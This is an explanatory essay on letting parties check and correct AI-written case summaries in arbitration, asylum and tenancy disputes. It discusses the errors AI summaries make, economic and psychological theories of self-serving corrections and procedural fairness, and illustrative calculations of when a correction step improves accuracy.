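# Letting Affected People Correct How an AI System Represents Their Case

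## What it means to let a party check an AI summary

Judges, caseworkers and arbitrators often decide cases from a summary of the forms, letters and interview transcripts on file. AI language models now write some of these summaries. The person or organisation whose case it is (the *party*) usually knows the case better than anyone, so an obvious safeguard is to show them the AI-written account (the *case summary*) and invite corrections before the decision. This stage is the *correction step*. It might make the record more accurate and make the procedure feel fairer to the people who go through it, but it can do either without the other.

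The American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court in the United States, offers an *AI Arbitrator* for two-party commercial and construction disputes that are decided on documents alone. The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities. The parties confirm or edit those summaries and comment on a further account of the whole case, and a human arbitrator then decides the dispute.

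The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses its Asylum Case Summarisation tool to condense interview transcripts for the officials who decide asylum claims. Applicants cannot see or correct the summaries of their own interviews, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing that calls for the tool's suspension. In October 2026, Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* added that the ministry still did not tell applicants when AI had summarised their case.

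### The chain from error to decision

Suppose a tenant asks an adjudicator for a rent reduction because her landlord was slow to fix a broken boiler. In this imaginary scheme, a landlord has 14 days to make repairs after hearing of a fault, and the tenant gets a reduction for every day beyond that. She writes on her claim form that she emailed the landlord on 13 November and that he repaired the boiler on 18 December, which is 21 days past the limit. The AI's summary reads: "The tenant states that she told the landlord about the boiler, which he repaired on 18 December." The summary omits the date of the email, so the adjudicator cannot count the days from it. This omission is a *material error*, meaning a false statement, distortion or omission in the summary that could change the decision.

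For the correction step to put this right, a whole series of things has to happen:

1. The summary contains an error.
2. The scheme shows the tenant the summary.
3. She notices that the date is missing.
4. She asks for it back.
5. Whoever controls the text accepts the change.
6. The adjudicator works from the corrected text.

Each step after the first can fail for ordinary reasons. The tenant, like the asylum applicants, may never see the summary. She may skim it, or notice the gap but think it too small to mention. A clerk may suspect her of changing her story and refuse the correction. The adjudicator may have read the first version, formed a view, and never opened the second.

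The process repairs an error only if all five links after the error hold, so one weak link limits the gain in accuracy. If each link holds 80% of the time, given that the ones before it held, the process repairs 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of errors. If the share of errors that parties notice (the *detection rate*) is only 20% and the other links stay at 80%, the process repairs about 8%. Even if every other link were perfect, it could repair no more than 20%. These numbers are made up, but the same multiplication applies to any scheme. The calculation leaves out any damage parties do by asking for changes that make a correct summary worse.

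The last link depends on how much the decision-maker relies on the summary. In a parliamentary answer, *Asylum*, the British minister Norris (2026) described the Home Office tool as an aid and said that officials must read all the evidence before deciding. An adjudicator who did the same in the tenant's case would find 13 November on her form, so adding the missing date to the summary would make little difference. Correcting a summary therefore helps most when the decision-maker reads little of the underlying evidence.

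A party can give the procedure a high fairness rating despite a break at almost any link in this chain. People tend to rate a procedure as fairer when it gives them a say, so a tenant who reads the summary, misses the gap and clicks "confirm" may well feel that the adjudicator has heard her. A tenant whose correction nobody opened may well feel the same, provided she never finds out.

### Four requests that look alike

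With the summary in front of her, the tenant may want several quite different things, and a comment box will take all of them.

A tenant may want the summary to state her case as she stated it, for example by restoring the date of 13 November that she gave on her form. Anyone who has the form can check this in a minute. The landlord has little reason to object, since the date was in the claim he had to answer. The *source record*, the material the AI summarized, is enough to decide whether to make this correction.

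Suppose, though, that she looks up the email and finds that she sent it on 3 November, so her form was wrong. A summary that restored the date from the form would match the source record, but she would still get a reduction for only 21 days instead of 31. She now needs to have the facts on file changed. For that she has to produce the email, and the landlord should have a chance to answer it, since she may have sent it to an address he had stopped using.

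Reading the summary may also prompt her to add a claim. She bought two electric heaters that winter, and she now thinks the landlord should pay for them. Her form never mentioned heaters, so the AI was right to leave them out. This is a new argument, and a scheme that accepts it as a correction gives whoever comments last an extra chance to argue. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) separate corrections from new arguments. They confine the arbitrator to the positions, arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions, for which they set deadlines and rights of reply, and they provide separately for comments on the AI's summaries. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) makes a similar distinction for automated decisions, between wrong values on file and evidence that the decision-maker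 neglected. Either can justify reversing a decision, but the remedy for the first is to correct an entry and for the second to consider the missing evidence.

Finally, the adjudicator may reject the claim for lack of a date, and the tenant may appeal. Her burden is now heavier because she is asking someone to undo a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) uses *contestability* to mean giving people information they can use to demand that a past decision be revoked. (Other writers use the term more broadly, for any system that lets affected people challenge its inputs, reasoning or outputs.) The paper distinguishes evidence good enough to trigger a review from evidence good enough to overturn the result. The dropped date would easily justify a review, but to overturn the result the tenant would have to show that the date changes the outcome.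 She can't make the case for either a review or a reversal if nobody let her see the summary.

Some schemes allow very few corrections after a decision. Under the American Arbitration Association's rules, a party has ten business days after the award to ask the arbitrator to fix clerical, typographical or calculation errors, and the arbitrator may not otherwise revisit the decision. An omission that misled the arbitrator about the merits would probably not qualify, so the correction step is close to the party's only chance to fix it.

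It helps to distinguish the four requests when reading the evidence, because experiments often test only one of them. A study of people appealing a decision, for example, cannot show whether they would have caught an error in the summary beforehand.

### Three outcomes and who can measure them

*Summary accuracy* is how well the summary matches the source record, as judged by someone other than the party. Measuring it requires the summary, the record and a careful reader, but careful readers disagree. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), junior doctors listened to 31 recorded calls about suspected heart attacks and rated summaries of them written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Two doctors rated each summary. Their scores matched exactly 62% of the time, but much of that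 agreement could be chance because nearly all scores were high. On a statistic that allows for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement averaged 0.19.

*Decision accuracy* is whether the decision is right on the true facts. An accurate summary doesn't guarantee this. With 13 November restored, the summary of the tenant's email is faithful, but the award is ten days short. Freiesleben and colleagues make the distinction precise for a system that decides on, say, loans. The ideal decision depends only on whether the applicant will repay. The decision that the applicant's true characteristics *x* warrant is to lend if the probability of repayment given *x* exceeds a threshold *τ*. The actual decision applies the same threshold to an estimated probability and uses the characteristics on file, which may differ from *x*. Correcting the file removes that difference,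 but it doesn't fix a bad estimate or identify an applicant who looks sound on every measure and defaults anyway. A human adjudicator with a flawless summary can likewise misapply the 14-day rule.

Only someone who knows the truth can measure how accurate a decision is, and in real disputes often nobody does. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing cases whose right answer they know. Officials use substitutes such as quality reviews or the rate of successful appeals.

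*Perceived fairness* is how fair people say the procedure was, usually on a rating scale. Only the party can supply this answer, however expert an outsider may be.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) illustrates how little one measure reveals about another. Specialists read every summary before officials could use it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Reviewers then checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. Because the specialists had already removed the bad summaries, this finding doesn't show what happens when an official relies on one. A survey asked officials how confident they were in the summaries, but nobody asked the applicants anything.

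### How summaries go wrong

The tenant's missing date is an *omission*. If the summary stated that the landlord made the repair on 13 November, that would be a *distortion*, in which real material is altered or wrongly connected. A sentence about a reminder she never claimed to have sent would be an *invention*. If she wrote "I think he was abroad" and the summary reads "The landlord was abroad", the error is a *lost qualification*, because the summary keeps her claim but drops her doubt.

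Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) measured how common these errors are in *DIAL-SUMMER*. Trained annotators checked 192 summaries of conversations between people and an AI assistant, all written by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They found at least one "hallucination", a term the paper uses for distortions as well as inventions, in 70.3% of the summaries. In 29.7%, the model skipped at least one speaker's turn entirely. In 20.8%, it presented something a speaker had said as plain fact. Ramnath and colleagues consider this last error tolerable in casual settings but serious in weighty ones. It is serious in a dispute, where "the tenant told the landlord" concedes a point that "the tenant states that she told the landlord" leaves open.

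These rates do not carry over to case files, because the conversations were short, the annotators were strict and the model is no longer recent. The balance of errors is quite different in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which compares models' answers about cancer research papers with those of experts. Across 75 answers, GPT-5 made 67 omissions, most of them minor, and no inventions or distortions. Part of the contrast comes from the paper's definition of an omission, which covered anything the experts had included and the model had not. Still, a stronger model can evidently stop inventing things long before it stops omitting them.

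AI summaries also still distort their sources. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Human raters found summaries by people more faithful and more informative than any of the models', though they found the prose of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent. According to the paper, the remaining errors in AI summaries often include shifted quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an error of cause that a doctor caught when reviewing an AI summary of a simulated patient record. The summary said a dose was raised because the patient's diabetes was worsening, but the record showed it was raised because the patient tolerated the lower dose.

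The hospital calls provide examples of the other kinds. When a doctor on the phone mentioned that a drug was under consideration or ready to give, GPT-4o several times listed it as given, an error that could affect treatment. It also named a diagnosis that neither doctor had mentioned, inferring it from a confused mental state and a history of liver disease. Raters marked such inferences as hallucinations even when they thought them medically sound, so it can be hard to decide what counts as "invention". Summaries may be especially likely to lose spoken doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that shortening the transcripts tended to remove conversational hedges, and that the formal hedges that replaced them did not make up for the loss. People interviewed about their own lives mostly use conversational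 hedges.

### Why "yes, that is right" proves little

Suppose the tenant reads the dateless summary and ticks a box to confirm it. Her tick is weak evidence that the summary is accurate, even if she is entirely honest. She is probably comparing the summary with her memory and not with her form, and because she knows when she sent the email, she can fill in the missing date without noticing. She may also never have heard of the 14-day rule, in which case she has no reason to look for a date. An omission is harder for her to catch than an invention, which at least puts a false sentence on the page that she might notice. For AI summaries of sworn witness testimony, *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) concentrates on pointing out omissions and unsupported claims, so that the person checking knows where to look.

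The tenant's approval of the summary also doesn't show that she is being honest. If the summary had wrongly dated the email 1 November, she would benefit from not correcting it. And if she had made up the whole story, she could still truthfully confirm that the summary described it fairly.

An objection doesn't settle whether the summary is accurate, and neither does a tick. If she asks for "early November" where her form has 13 November, she may be correcting her own mistake or improving her claim, and the request looks the same either way. A *self-serving correction* is a change that favours the party and makes the record less accurate. Somebody has to go back to the form and the email to tell it from a genuine correction.

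## Theory: when a party's correction makes a record more accurate

The tenant knows more about her boiler than the adjudicator does, but she also benefits if mistakes in her favor go uncorrected. A theory of when to accept her corrections has to account for both. Psychologists and lawyers have mostly asked how much control a party should have over the evidence, while economists have asked when an interested party's statements carry any information.

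### Who should control the evidence

In "A Theory of Procedure" (1978), the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker say that dispute resolution aims at truth (getting the facts right) and justice (a fair outcome reached by a fair process). Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, explains that, in their view, which aim comes first usually depends on how the parties' outcomes are related. In a *cognitive conflict*, everybody involved is better off with the correct answer, as scientists ideally are. In a *conflict of interest*, one side's gain is the other's loss, and the two will never agree that a particular solution is correct. Thibaut and Walker put lawsuits, including criminal trials, in this category.

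Thibaut and Walker distinguish *decision control*, the power to dictate the outcome, from *process control*, the power to develop and select the information behind it. For cognitive conflicts, they would give both to a neutral decision-maker, who can follow a single search strategy and is therefore more likely to find what is relevant. For conflicts of interest, they would leave the decision with the neutral person but give the parties much of the process control. Parties can describe their circumstances in full detail, and people tend to find a result fairer when they have influenced the evidence. Thibaut and Walker accept that evidence from self-interested parties may be biased.

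A correction step gives the party a small amount of process control, but it doesn't fit neatly into Thibaut and Walker's scheme. In that scheme, a conflict is cognitive only if both sides gain from the right answer. Anyone can look up whether the summary gives the date on the tenant's form, but the landlord would do better if the date stayed missing. For the rare disputes that mix cognitive conflict with conflict of interest, Thibaut and Walker proposed handling questions of truth in a separate stage with its own procedure. For an AI summary, a neutral person would compare the summary with the source record, with the parties pointing out where to look, before anyone argues about how much weight the facts deserve.

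An early experiment by Lind, Thibaut and Walker, described by Sevier, supports having a neutral person involved. Participants gathered facts for a court, some as advocates for a client and others as neutral investigators. Both groups searched about equally hard, but the advocates reported almost none of the facts that hurt their client, while the investigators reported favourable and unfavourable facts in nearly equal proportions. A tenant can behave like the advocates without lying, by correcting every error that hurts her and keeping quiet about the ones that help her.

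Another experiment by Thibaut and colleagues points the other way. Decision-makers let the outcomes of similar earlier cases influence their judgment in an inquisitorial procedure, where no advocates present the evidence, but not when they heard from advocates. An adjudicator who has read forty boiler summaries this month might well see the forty-first as more of the same, and an objection from the tenant could prompt a second look.

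Sevier disputes the claim that all legal cases are conflicts of interest. In his experiments, members of the public saw some cases, such as murders where the killer's identity is in dispute, as much more about truth than justice. These results are evidence about which procedures people will accept, but they don't show which procedures find the facts.

The psychologist Gerald Leventhal drew up a list of rules in 1980 that covers more than courtrooms. *Organizational Justice*, a review of this research, credits him with extending the idea of fair procedure to decisions that allocate resources. On his account people regard such a procedure as fair when it is consistent, suppresses bias and meets ethical standards, and when it satisfies three further rules that bear directly on a correction step:

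- *Accuracy*: the decision rests on good information and informed opinion, with as little error as possible.
- *Correctability*: people have opportunities to get decisions modified or reversed at various points in the process.
- *Representativeness*: the process reflects the concerns, values and outlook of the important groups it affects.

Showing the tenant her summary helps with correctability and lets her get her concerns into the file. Its effect on accuracy depends on how her correction requests are handled. Leventhal's rules also describe what people *judge* to be fair, and people can be wrong about whether a procedure is accurate.

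### Appeals as a way to use what losers know

In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), the economist Steven Shavell argues that legal systems have appeals, rather than spending the money on better trials, because litigants have information about mistakes. If the disappointed side decides whether to appeal, the higher tribunal hears only some cases, and the system removes errors more cheaply than by improving every trial. This also explains why the right to start an appeal belongs to the litigant and not to the higher tribunal, which doesn't know where the mistakes are.

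The saving is greatest if the people who appeal are mainly those who lost because of a mistake, and the cost of appealing can deter the others. Suppose a successful appeal is worth £500, and the appeal tribunal reverses 80% of wrong decisions and 20% of right ones. An appeal is then worth £400 on average to someone who lost wrongly and £100 to someone who lost rightly. If appealing costs £200, only people who lost wrongly will appeal. In general, if the stake is *L*, the chance of reversal is *p* for wrong decisions and *q* for right ones, and an appeal costs *k*, only people who lost wrongly will appeal when *qL* < *k* < *pL*.

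This result assumes that litigants know whether the decision was wrong, that the tribunal reverses wrong decisions more often than right ones, that the cost of appealing falls between the expected gain from appealing a right decision and the expected gain from appealing a wrong one, and that the stakes are similar from case to case. When checking a summary is free, *k* is zero, and cost no longer separates parties whose summaries are wrong from parties whose summaries are right. A tenant with a good summary can type "early November" into the comment box as easily as another tenant can restore a missing date. The assumption about knowledge is also weaker here, because a litigant on appeal has read the decision, whereas a party who checks a summary beforehand has to guess which details will matter.

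A fee would bring back some of the sorting, but only crudely, because stakes differ. The £200 fee would deter a wronged tenant with £200 at stake, whose appeal is worth £160 on average, but not someone with a bad case and £2,000 at stake, whose appeal is worth £400.

Edward Schwartz argued in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* that the sorting may also break down if judges draw inferences from the appeal itself. If only wronged litigants appeal, an appeal is evidence of a mistake, and a rational judge would reverse without studying the case. Once litigants realise this, those whose cases were rightly decided will appeal too. In his *Reply* (1996), Shavell identified the disputed assumption that appeal judges decide only on what happened at trial and infer nothing from the fact that somebody appealed, even when that fact is informative. A correction scheme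 can make this a rule by requiring whoever handles a request to decide it on the source record alone. If handlers instead treat a request as evidence of an error, people will soon request corrections without cause.

Appeals may also improve decisions that nobody appeals. Shavell (2006) argues that adjudicators who can foresee an appeal will decide better in order to avoid one. The prospect of correction does not give a language model this incentive, so any similar effect would have to come from the organisation that runs it, and only if that organisation tracks the corrections. A correction step could easily make the summaries less accurate instead, because staff who know that parties will read them may stop reading them closely themselves, leaving more errors for the parties to catch.

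### What an opponent's reply adds

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts study what happens when parties can withhold facts but can't lie about them. They find that a single party may be enough to reveal the facts if the decision-maker is sophisticated, knows what information should exist, and knows what the party wants. Suppose the adjudicator knows that the tenant has a dated email and that an earlier date would help her. If she doesn't produce it, the adjudicator can assume the date is late, so the tenant does better by producing it unless the date is the latest possible.

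An adjudicator who takes the file at face value never makes that inference, but competition between the parties can still bring out the information if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Because an early date helps the tenant and a late one helps the landlord, one of them has a reason to produce the email whatever its date. More generally, according to Gentzkow and Kamenica, all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

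It matters that the landlord can reply, because the tenant may leave a wrong date uncorrected if it favours her, and he has a reason to object to it. If she asks to change the date on her form to an earlier one, he can ask to see the email.

This argument still holds when checking is free, because it already assumes that disclosure is free. But it also assumes that the parties know the facts, can prove them and have opposed interests, and these assumptions may not hold. The landlord wasn't at the caseworker's interview with the tenant, so he can't tell whether the summary is right unless he sees the transcript. An asylum applicant has no private opponent, so an official has to look for the errors that favour the applicant. If nobody recorded the interview, neither side can prove what was said.

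Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, reports on 120 resolved legal challenges to algorithmic decisions. Challengers who had at least partial access to the evidence won 101 of 109 cases, and those with none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that selection effects almost certainly explain much of the difference, since strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. The coding may also widen the gap, because in borderline cases Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with a good case are more likely to be able to do. We therefore can't tell from these numbers how much access helps. Whatever the size of that effect, a tenant who sees the summary but not her own form has to argue from memory.

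Competition between parties increases disclosure in some models and reduces it in others, according to *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020). In the paper's model, parties with directly opposed interests typically reveal everything. Each could reveal the whole truth alone, so none will accept a worse result than full disclosure would give it. None can do better either, because their gains and losses cancel out and no other party will accept less.

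### When a request is only talk

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. Suppose the tenant reported the fault by phone and there is no record of the call. The adjudicator knows only that the landlord was between 0 and 40 days over the limit, with every length equally likely, and wants to award the true number of days. The tenant wants four days more than that. If the adjudicator believed exact figures, the tenant would add four days to the true number, so the adjudicator can't trust exact figures.

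The adjudicator can believe a vaguer message. Suppose the tenant reports only whether the delay was "short" (under 12 days) or "long", and the adjudicator awards the midpoint of the range, 6 or 26 days. A tenant whose true delay was 12 days would like 16, and both awards are ten days away from that, so she is indifferent. Tenants with shorter delays prefer to say "short" and those with longer delays prefer to say "long", so everyone tells the truth. Crawford and Sobel proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that in models of this type the informed side always reveals only which interval the truth lies in. The more the two sides' wishes differ, the less the message can convey. If the tenant wanted ten extra days instead of four, the adjudicator could not rely even on "short" or "long".

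*Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, explains that full honesty is possible when the two sides want the same thing, but that messages are no more informative than babbling when their interests are strictly opposed. The model assumes that sending messages is free, so free checking is consistent with it. A comment box that accepts unsupported statements is a cheap-talk channel. The source record makes a correction request more than cheap talk, but only if somebody opens the record.

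Many correction requests fall between verifiable disclosure and cheap talk, because a false request carries some cost. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two as ends of a continuum. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Costly Talk*, models a case in between, where two fully informed parties have conflicting interests and bigger lies cost more. Neither party will tell a lie that costs more than winning is worth. Within that limit, each sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and the decision-maker can recover only part of the truth from conflicting reports. Vaccari also finds that making lies more costly for one party leads the other to reveal more.

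This suggests that asking the tenant to name the page of her form where the date appears would work better than charging an appeal fee. Answering takes her a minute if the date is there and much more effort if it isn't, whereas a fee costs honest and dishonest people the same amount.

### A condition for greater accuracy

These models identify the forces at work, but none of them gives the net effect on a pile of summaries. A little arithmetic does. Treat each summary as either sound or containing one material error, and define:

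- *e*, the share of summaries with an error;
- *r*, the share of parties who respond when shown a faulty summary;
- *d*, the detection rate among those who respond;
- *a*, the share of true corrections that the scheme accepts;
- *g*, the share of sound summaries that draw a self-serving correction;
- *b*, the share of those self-serving corrections that the scheme accepts.

The correction step repairs *e·r·d·a* of all summaries and spoils *(1−e)·g·b* of them. The share with errors afterwards is therefore

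*e − e·r·d·a + (1−e)·g·b*,

and the step improves summary accuracy when

*e·r·d·a > (1−e)·g·b*.

This example uses *e* = 0.09, *r* = 0.6, *d* = 0.5, *a* = 0.9, *g* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.3. Of 1,000 summaries, 90 contain errors. The affected parties respond in 54 of those cases and notice the error in 27, and the scheme accepts about 24 of their corrections. Parties also submit self-serving corrections to about 46 of the 910 accurate summaries, and the scheme accepts about 14. Errors fall from 9.0% to about 7.9%. If the scheme accepts 60% of the self-serving corrections instead of 30%, errors rise to about 9.3%. The error rate stays at 9.0% when *b* is about 0.53.

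These values are illustrative, and only *e* comes from a real pilot. It is the share of AI summaries that Home Office specialists removed as inaccurate or incomplete, though some of those faults may have been too small to change a decision. Measured values of *d* and *g* have to come from experiments and schemes in operation.

In the example, which uses made-up numbers, about 73 requests arrive and only 27 are genuine, so a clerk who trusted every request would be wrong more often than right. Only one party in twenty with a sound summary makes an unjustified request, but there are so many more sound summaries than faulty ones that these requests outnumber the genuine ones.

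The balance between errors fixed and errors introduced also gets worse as AI improves. Rearranging the condition shows that the correction step helps only if *e* is greater than *g·b / (g·b + r·d·a)*, which is about 5.3% with the original values. If a better model cut the error rate to 2% and nothing else changed, the correction step would raise it to about 2.9%. A scheme that helps at first can therefore start to do harm as the summariser improves, unless the scheme also gets better at refusing bad requests.

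The formula assumes that everyone who notices an error reports it, which can overstate the benefit of the correction step. If half the errors favour the party and parties don't report those, the step corrects only about 12 summaries per 1,000 and still introduces errors into 14, so the error rate rises slightly, to about 9.2%.

A landlord brought in as a second checker will report the errors that favour the tenant. If he responds and notices errors at the same rates as she does, he recovers the missing 12 repairs. But he will also make self-serving requests, and if he makes them as often as she does, the scheme spoils about 27 summaries and errors end up at 9.3%. On these numbers, at least, giving each side a separate comment box achieves nothing, and adding the landlord helps only when each party can see and answer the other's requests. If their replies cut *b* from 0.3 to 0.1, errors fall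 to about 7.5%.

Honest mistakes also count towards *g*, because it classifies changes by their effect on the record. If a tenant mistakenly remembers telling her landlord in early November and asks for the summary of her form to say so, the change makes the summary just as inaccurate as if she had lied. So *g* can be well above zero even in a population of honest people.

### What a check against the source record changes

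Suppose the clerk has to check every request against the source record before deciding it. The missing date, 13 November, is on the tenant's form, so the clerk accepts her correction, and *a* should be close to 1 for requests of this kind. "Early November" isn't on the form, so *b* should be close to 0. The table keeps the other values from the example and varies only how the scheme treats requests.

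| Treatment of requests | *a* | *b* | Summaries with errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction step | – | – | 9.0% |
| Accept everything | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.9% |
| Accept what sounds plausible | 0.9 | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| Check the record | 0.85 | 0.05 | 6.9% |
| Check the record and refuse if in any doubt | 0.5 | 0.05 | 7.9% |

Letting a party edit the text directly corresponds to the "accept everything" row. Strictness also has a drawback, as the last row shows. A clerk who rejects nearly all the bad requests, but also half of the good ones, does no better than one who goes by plausibility.

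In the table, *a* is 0.85 for a checked request because the record is sometimes unclear. A transcript may have a gap at the crucial word, or an interpreter may have chosen an ambiguous word. Someone then has to decide who bears the burden of proof. A rule that the summary stands unless the party proves it wrong will lower *a* most for people whose records are poor.

The value of *b* also doesn't fall to zero. The tenant can ask the clerk to add a sentence that helps her and delete one that hurts her, and the record may support every remaining sentence. Each change then passes a line-by-line check, but the summary as a whole becomes lopsided. To catch this, the clerk has to check what the summary now omits, which means reading more of the record than the passage the tenant cited. The landlord would probably notice the imbalance sooner than the clerk.

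Checking a summary against the record can't fix a mistake in the record itself. If the tenant's form has the wrong date, a careful clerk will refuse to put the right date in a summary of the form, because the summary must match the form. The scheme therefore needs a separate way to submit new evidence.

The check saves the clerk time for the reason Shavell gave about appeals. The party has already found the place, so the clerk reads a page or two in 73 cases instead of rereading 1,000 files. The clerk could save more time by first checking whether a request cites anything in the record. Shavell (2010) recommends something similar for the courts, where appellants could choose to have the appeal court first decide whether to hear the case. But citing a page is harder for someone who reads poorly or is working in a second language, and a scheme that requires it without offering help will lower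 *r* among the people who may need corrections most.

### Whether the extra safeguard is worth it

A correction step that improves accuracy may still not be worth adding. The US Supreme Court set out a constitutional test for this kind of question in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and informed him by letter that it had provisionally decided he was no longer disabled. He wrote back disputing one description of his condition, but the agency stopped the benefits anyway. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing with evidence before the payments ended.

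The Court disagreed. To decide how much procedure the Constitution requires, it weighs the private interest at stake against the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of additional procedure. It also considers the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and the "probable value, if any" of an additional safeguard.

Eldridge's case predates AI summaries but involved a similar process. The procedure in force required the agency to give the recipient a summary of the evidence against them whenever its provisional view differed from the recipient's. Before the agency made its final determination, the recipient could inspect the medical reports and the rest of the file, reply in writing and add evidence. The procedure therefore already included a correction step with access to the source record, and the legal argument was about whether recipients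 should also get a hearing.

The accuracy condition gives a rough estimate of the "probable value" of a correction step. With a record check, parties in the example make about 73 requests per 1,000 cases, and there are about 21 fewer faulty summaries. If each check takes ten minutes, the clerk spends about 12 hours in total, or 35 minutes for every faulty summary avoided. This leaves out the cost of sending the summaries and the time spent waiting for replies, and some of the 21 would have made no difference to a decision-maker who reads the file. Thirty-five minutes is very little time to spend on avoiding a faulty summary in an asylum or disability benefit case, though it may be too much for a £20 refund.

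Higher stakes also give people more reason to read the summary carefully, which raises *r* and *d*, and more reason to make false corrections in their own favor, which raises *g*. A scheme for asylum or disability claims therefore can't assume the 5% in the example, and it needs a clerk who checks the file more than a lower-stakes scheme does.

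## Experiments on voice and perceived fairness

A clerk may keep the summaries accurate by checking every correction request against the file, but the tenant sees little of that work. She does notice whether anyone asked for her view. Psychologists call the chance to put one's views to a decision-maker *voice*, and since the 1970s they have tested how it affects people's opinion of a procedure. People who had voice usually rate the procedure as fairer than people who had none, a pattern called the *voice effect*.

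*Organizational Justice* reports that Thibaut and Walker found, in staged legal disputes, that disputants thought a procedure fair when it gave them process control. In 1977 the psychologist Robert Folger studied voice outside legal disputes. He varied whether people had a voice and whether their outcomes improved over time, and measured how unfairly treated they felt.

Anyone who argues a case before a judge gets both a hearing and a chance to change the verdict, and high fairness ratings could come from either. The difference matters for a correction step, because it can easily give people a hearing without a chance to change the outcome.

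### Speaking before and after the decision

*Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) separated the effect of having a say from the effect of influencing the decision by letting some people speak only when it was too late to change anything. The 179 participants, all male undergraduates, had to draw up schedules, and everyone's final goal was ten. One group had no say. A second group heard the goal and then gave their opinion of it (*post-decision voice*). For the third group, the experimenter proposed twelve schedules, listened to their opinions, and then lowered the goal to ten (*pre-decision voice*). Within each group, some participants received information relevant to the task, some received irrelevant information and some received none, giving a 3×3 design with about 20 people in each combination.

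On a 5-point scale, ratings of procedural fairness averaged 2.43 without voice, 3.15 with voice after the decision and 3.70 with voice before it. All three groups ended up with the same goal. The post-decision group spoke too late to affect that goal, but its average rating was still 0.72 points higher than that of the group without voice, compared with 1.27 points higher for the pre-decision group. Relevant information also raised the ratings.

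Lind and colleagues also asked participants how much control they felt they had, and used the answers in a *mediation analysis*. Suppose voice raises the fairness rating by *c* points in total. Some of this may run through control: voice raises felt control by *a* points, and each point of felt control adds *b* points of fairness. The remainder, *c′*, is the difference voice still makes between people who feel equally in control, so that

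*c = ab + c′*.

Lind and colleagues found that perceived control explains some, but not all, of voice's effect on perceived fairness, which suggests that people don't want voice only for the control it brings.

This split is less reliable than the total. The experimenters assigned voice at random but couldn't assign the feeling of control, so participants who rate everything highly will inflate *b*. A crude measure of control lowers *b*, because the part of the feeling it misses is counted in *c′*.

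The 0.55-point gap between the two voice groups is also hard to interpret, because participants with pre-decision voice saw the goal fall by two schedules after they spoke. They had apparently changed the decision. An extra group that was consulted beforehand but still given the originally proposed goal would have shown how much voice matters to someone who fails to persuade, such as a tenant whose correction the clerk refuses.

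The experiment couldn't measure accuracy because a work goal has no right answer. Participants gave an opinion about a number, and nobody asked them to check an account of anything they had said.

### Influence or respect

Researchers explain the voice effect in two ways. On the *instrumental* account, people value voice because it may get them a better outcome. On the *non-instrumental* account, they value it for its own sake. In one version of this second account, the relational model, people take an invitation to speak as a sign that the authority respects them and regards them as full members of the group.

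The two accounts make different predictions about the tenant. If she cares about influence, her fairness rating should depend on whether she thinks a correction can still change the award, so a comment box that opens after the decision should not raise her rating. If she cares about respect, the invitation to correct should raise her rating even when she finds nothing to correct, and a curt refusal could undo the benefit. Both accounts predict that a correction step before the decision will raise her rating, so good ratings for a scheme with that step don't show which account is right.

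Researchers can test the instrumental account by asking people what they expect to win. In *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) asked 129 undergraduates to list uses for a cardboard box and told them that the more creative half would win $5. Some then filled in a form explaining why their ideas were more creative than other people's. The experimenter told the rest that participants normally did this, but that today they would write about their hometown instead. Everyone rated the procedure before learning the result, so success could not affect the ratings as it may have done in the 1990 experiment.

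Voice raised the average fairness rating from 6.48 to 6.88 on an 8-point scale. It also made people more confident of winning, even though only half could win and giving everyone a form doesn't improve anyone's odds. But this confidence was almost uncorrelated with the fairness ratings (0.035), and there was no evidence in the mediation analysis that it explained the higher ratings.

The result does not contradict Lind and colleagues, because having control is different from expecting to win. A tenant may be glad to have some influence over what the adjudicator reads and still expect to lose.

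In a second experiment, with 355 people, Hildreth and colleagues added a group who wrote about their hometown without hearing of a form. Fairness ratings averaged 6.58 with voice, 6.28 in this new group and 6.09 among people who knew they had lost a say. The psychologist Kees van den Bos had examined in 1999 what researchers mean by a "no-voice" procedure, and in this experiment the explanation for the gain from voice depended on which no-voice group was the comparison. Feeling valued accounted for part of the gain over people who knew they had lost a say, as the relational model predicts, but not for the gain over people who had never heard of the form.

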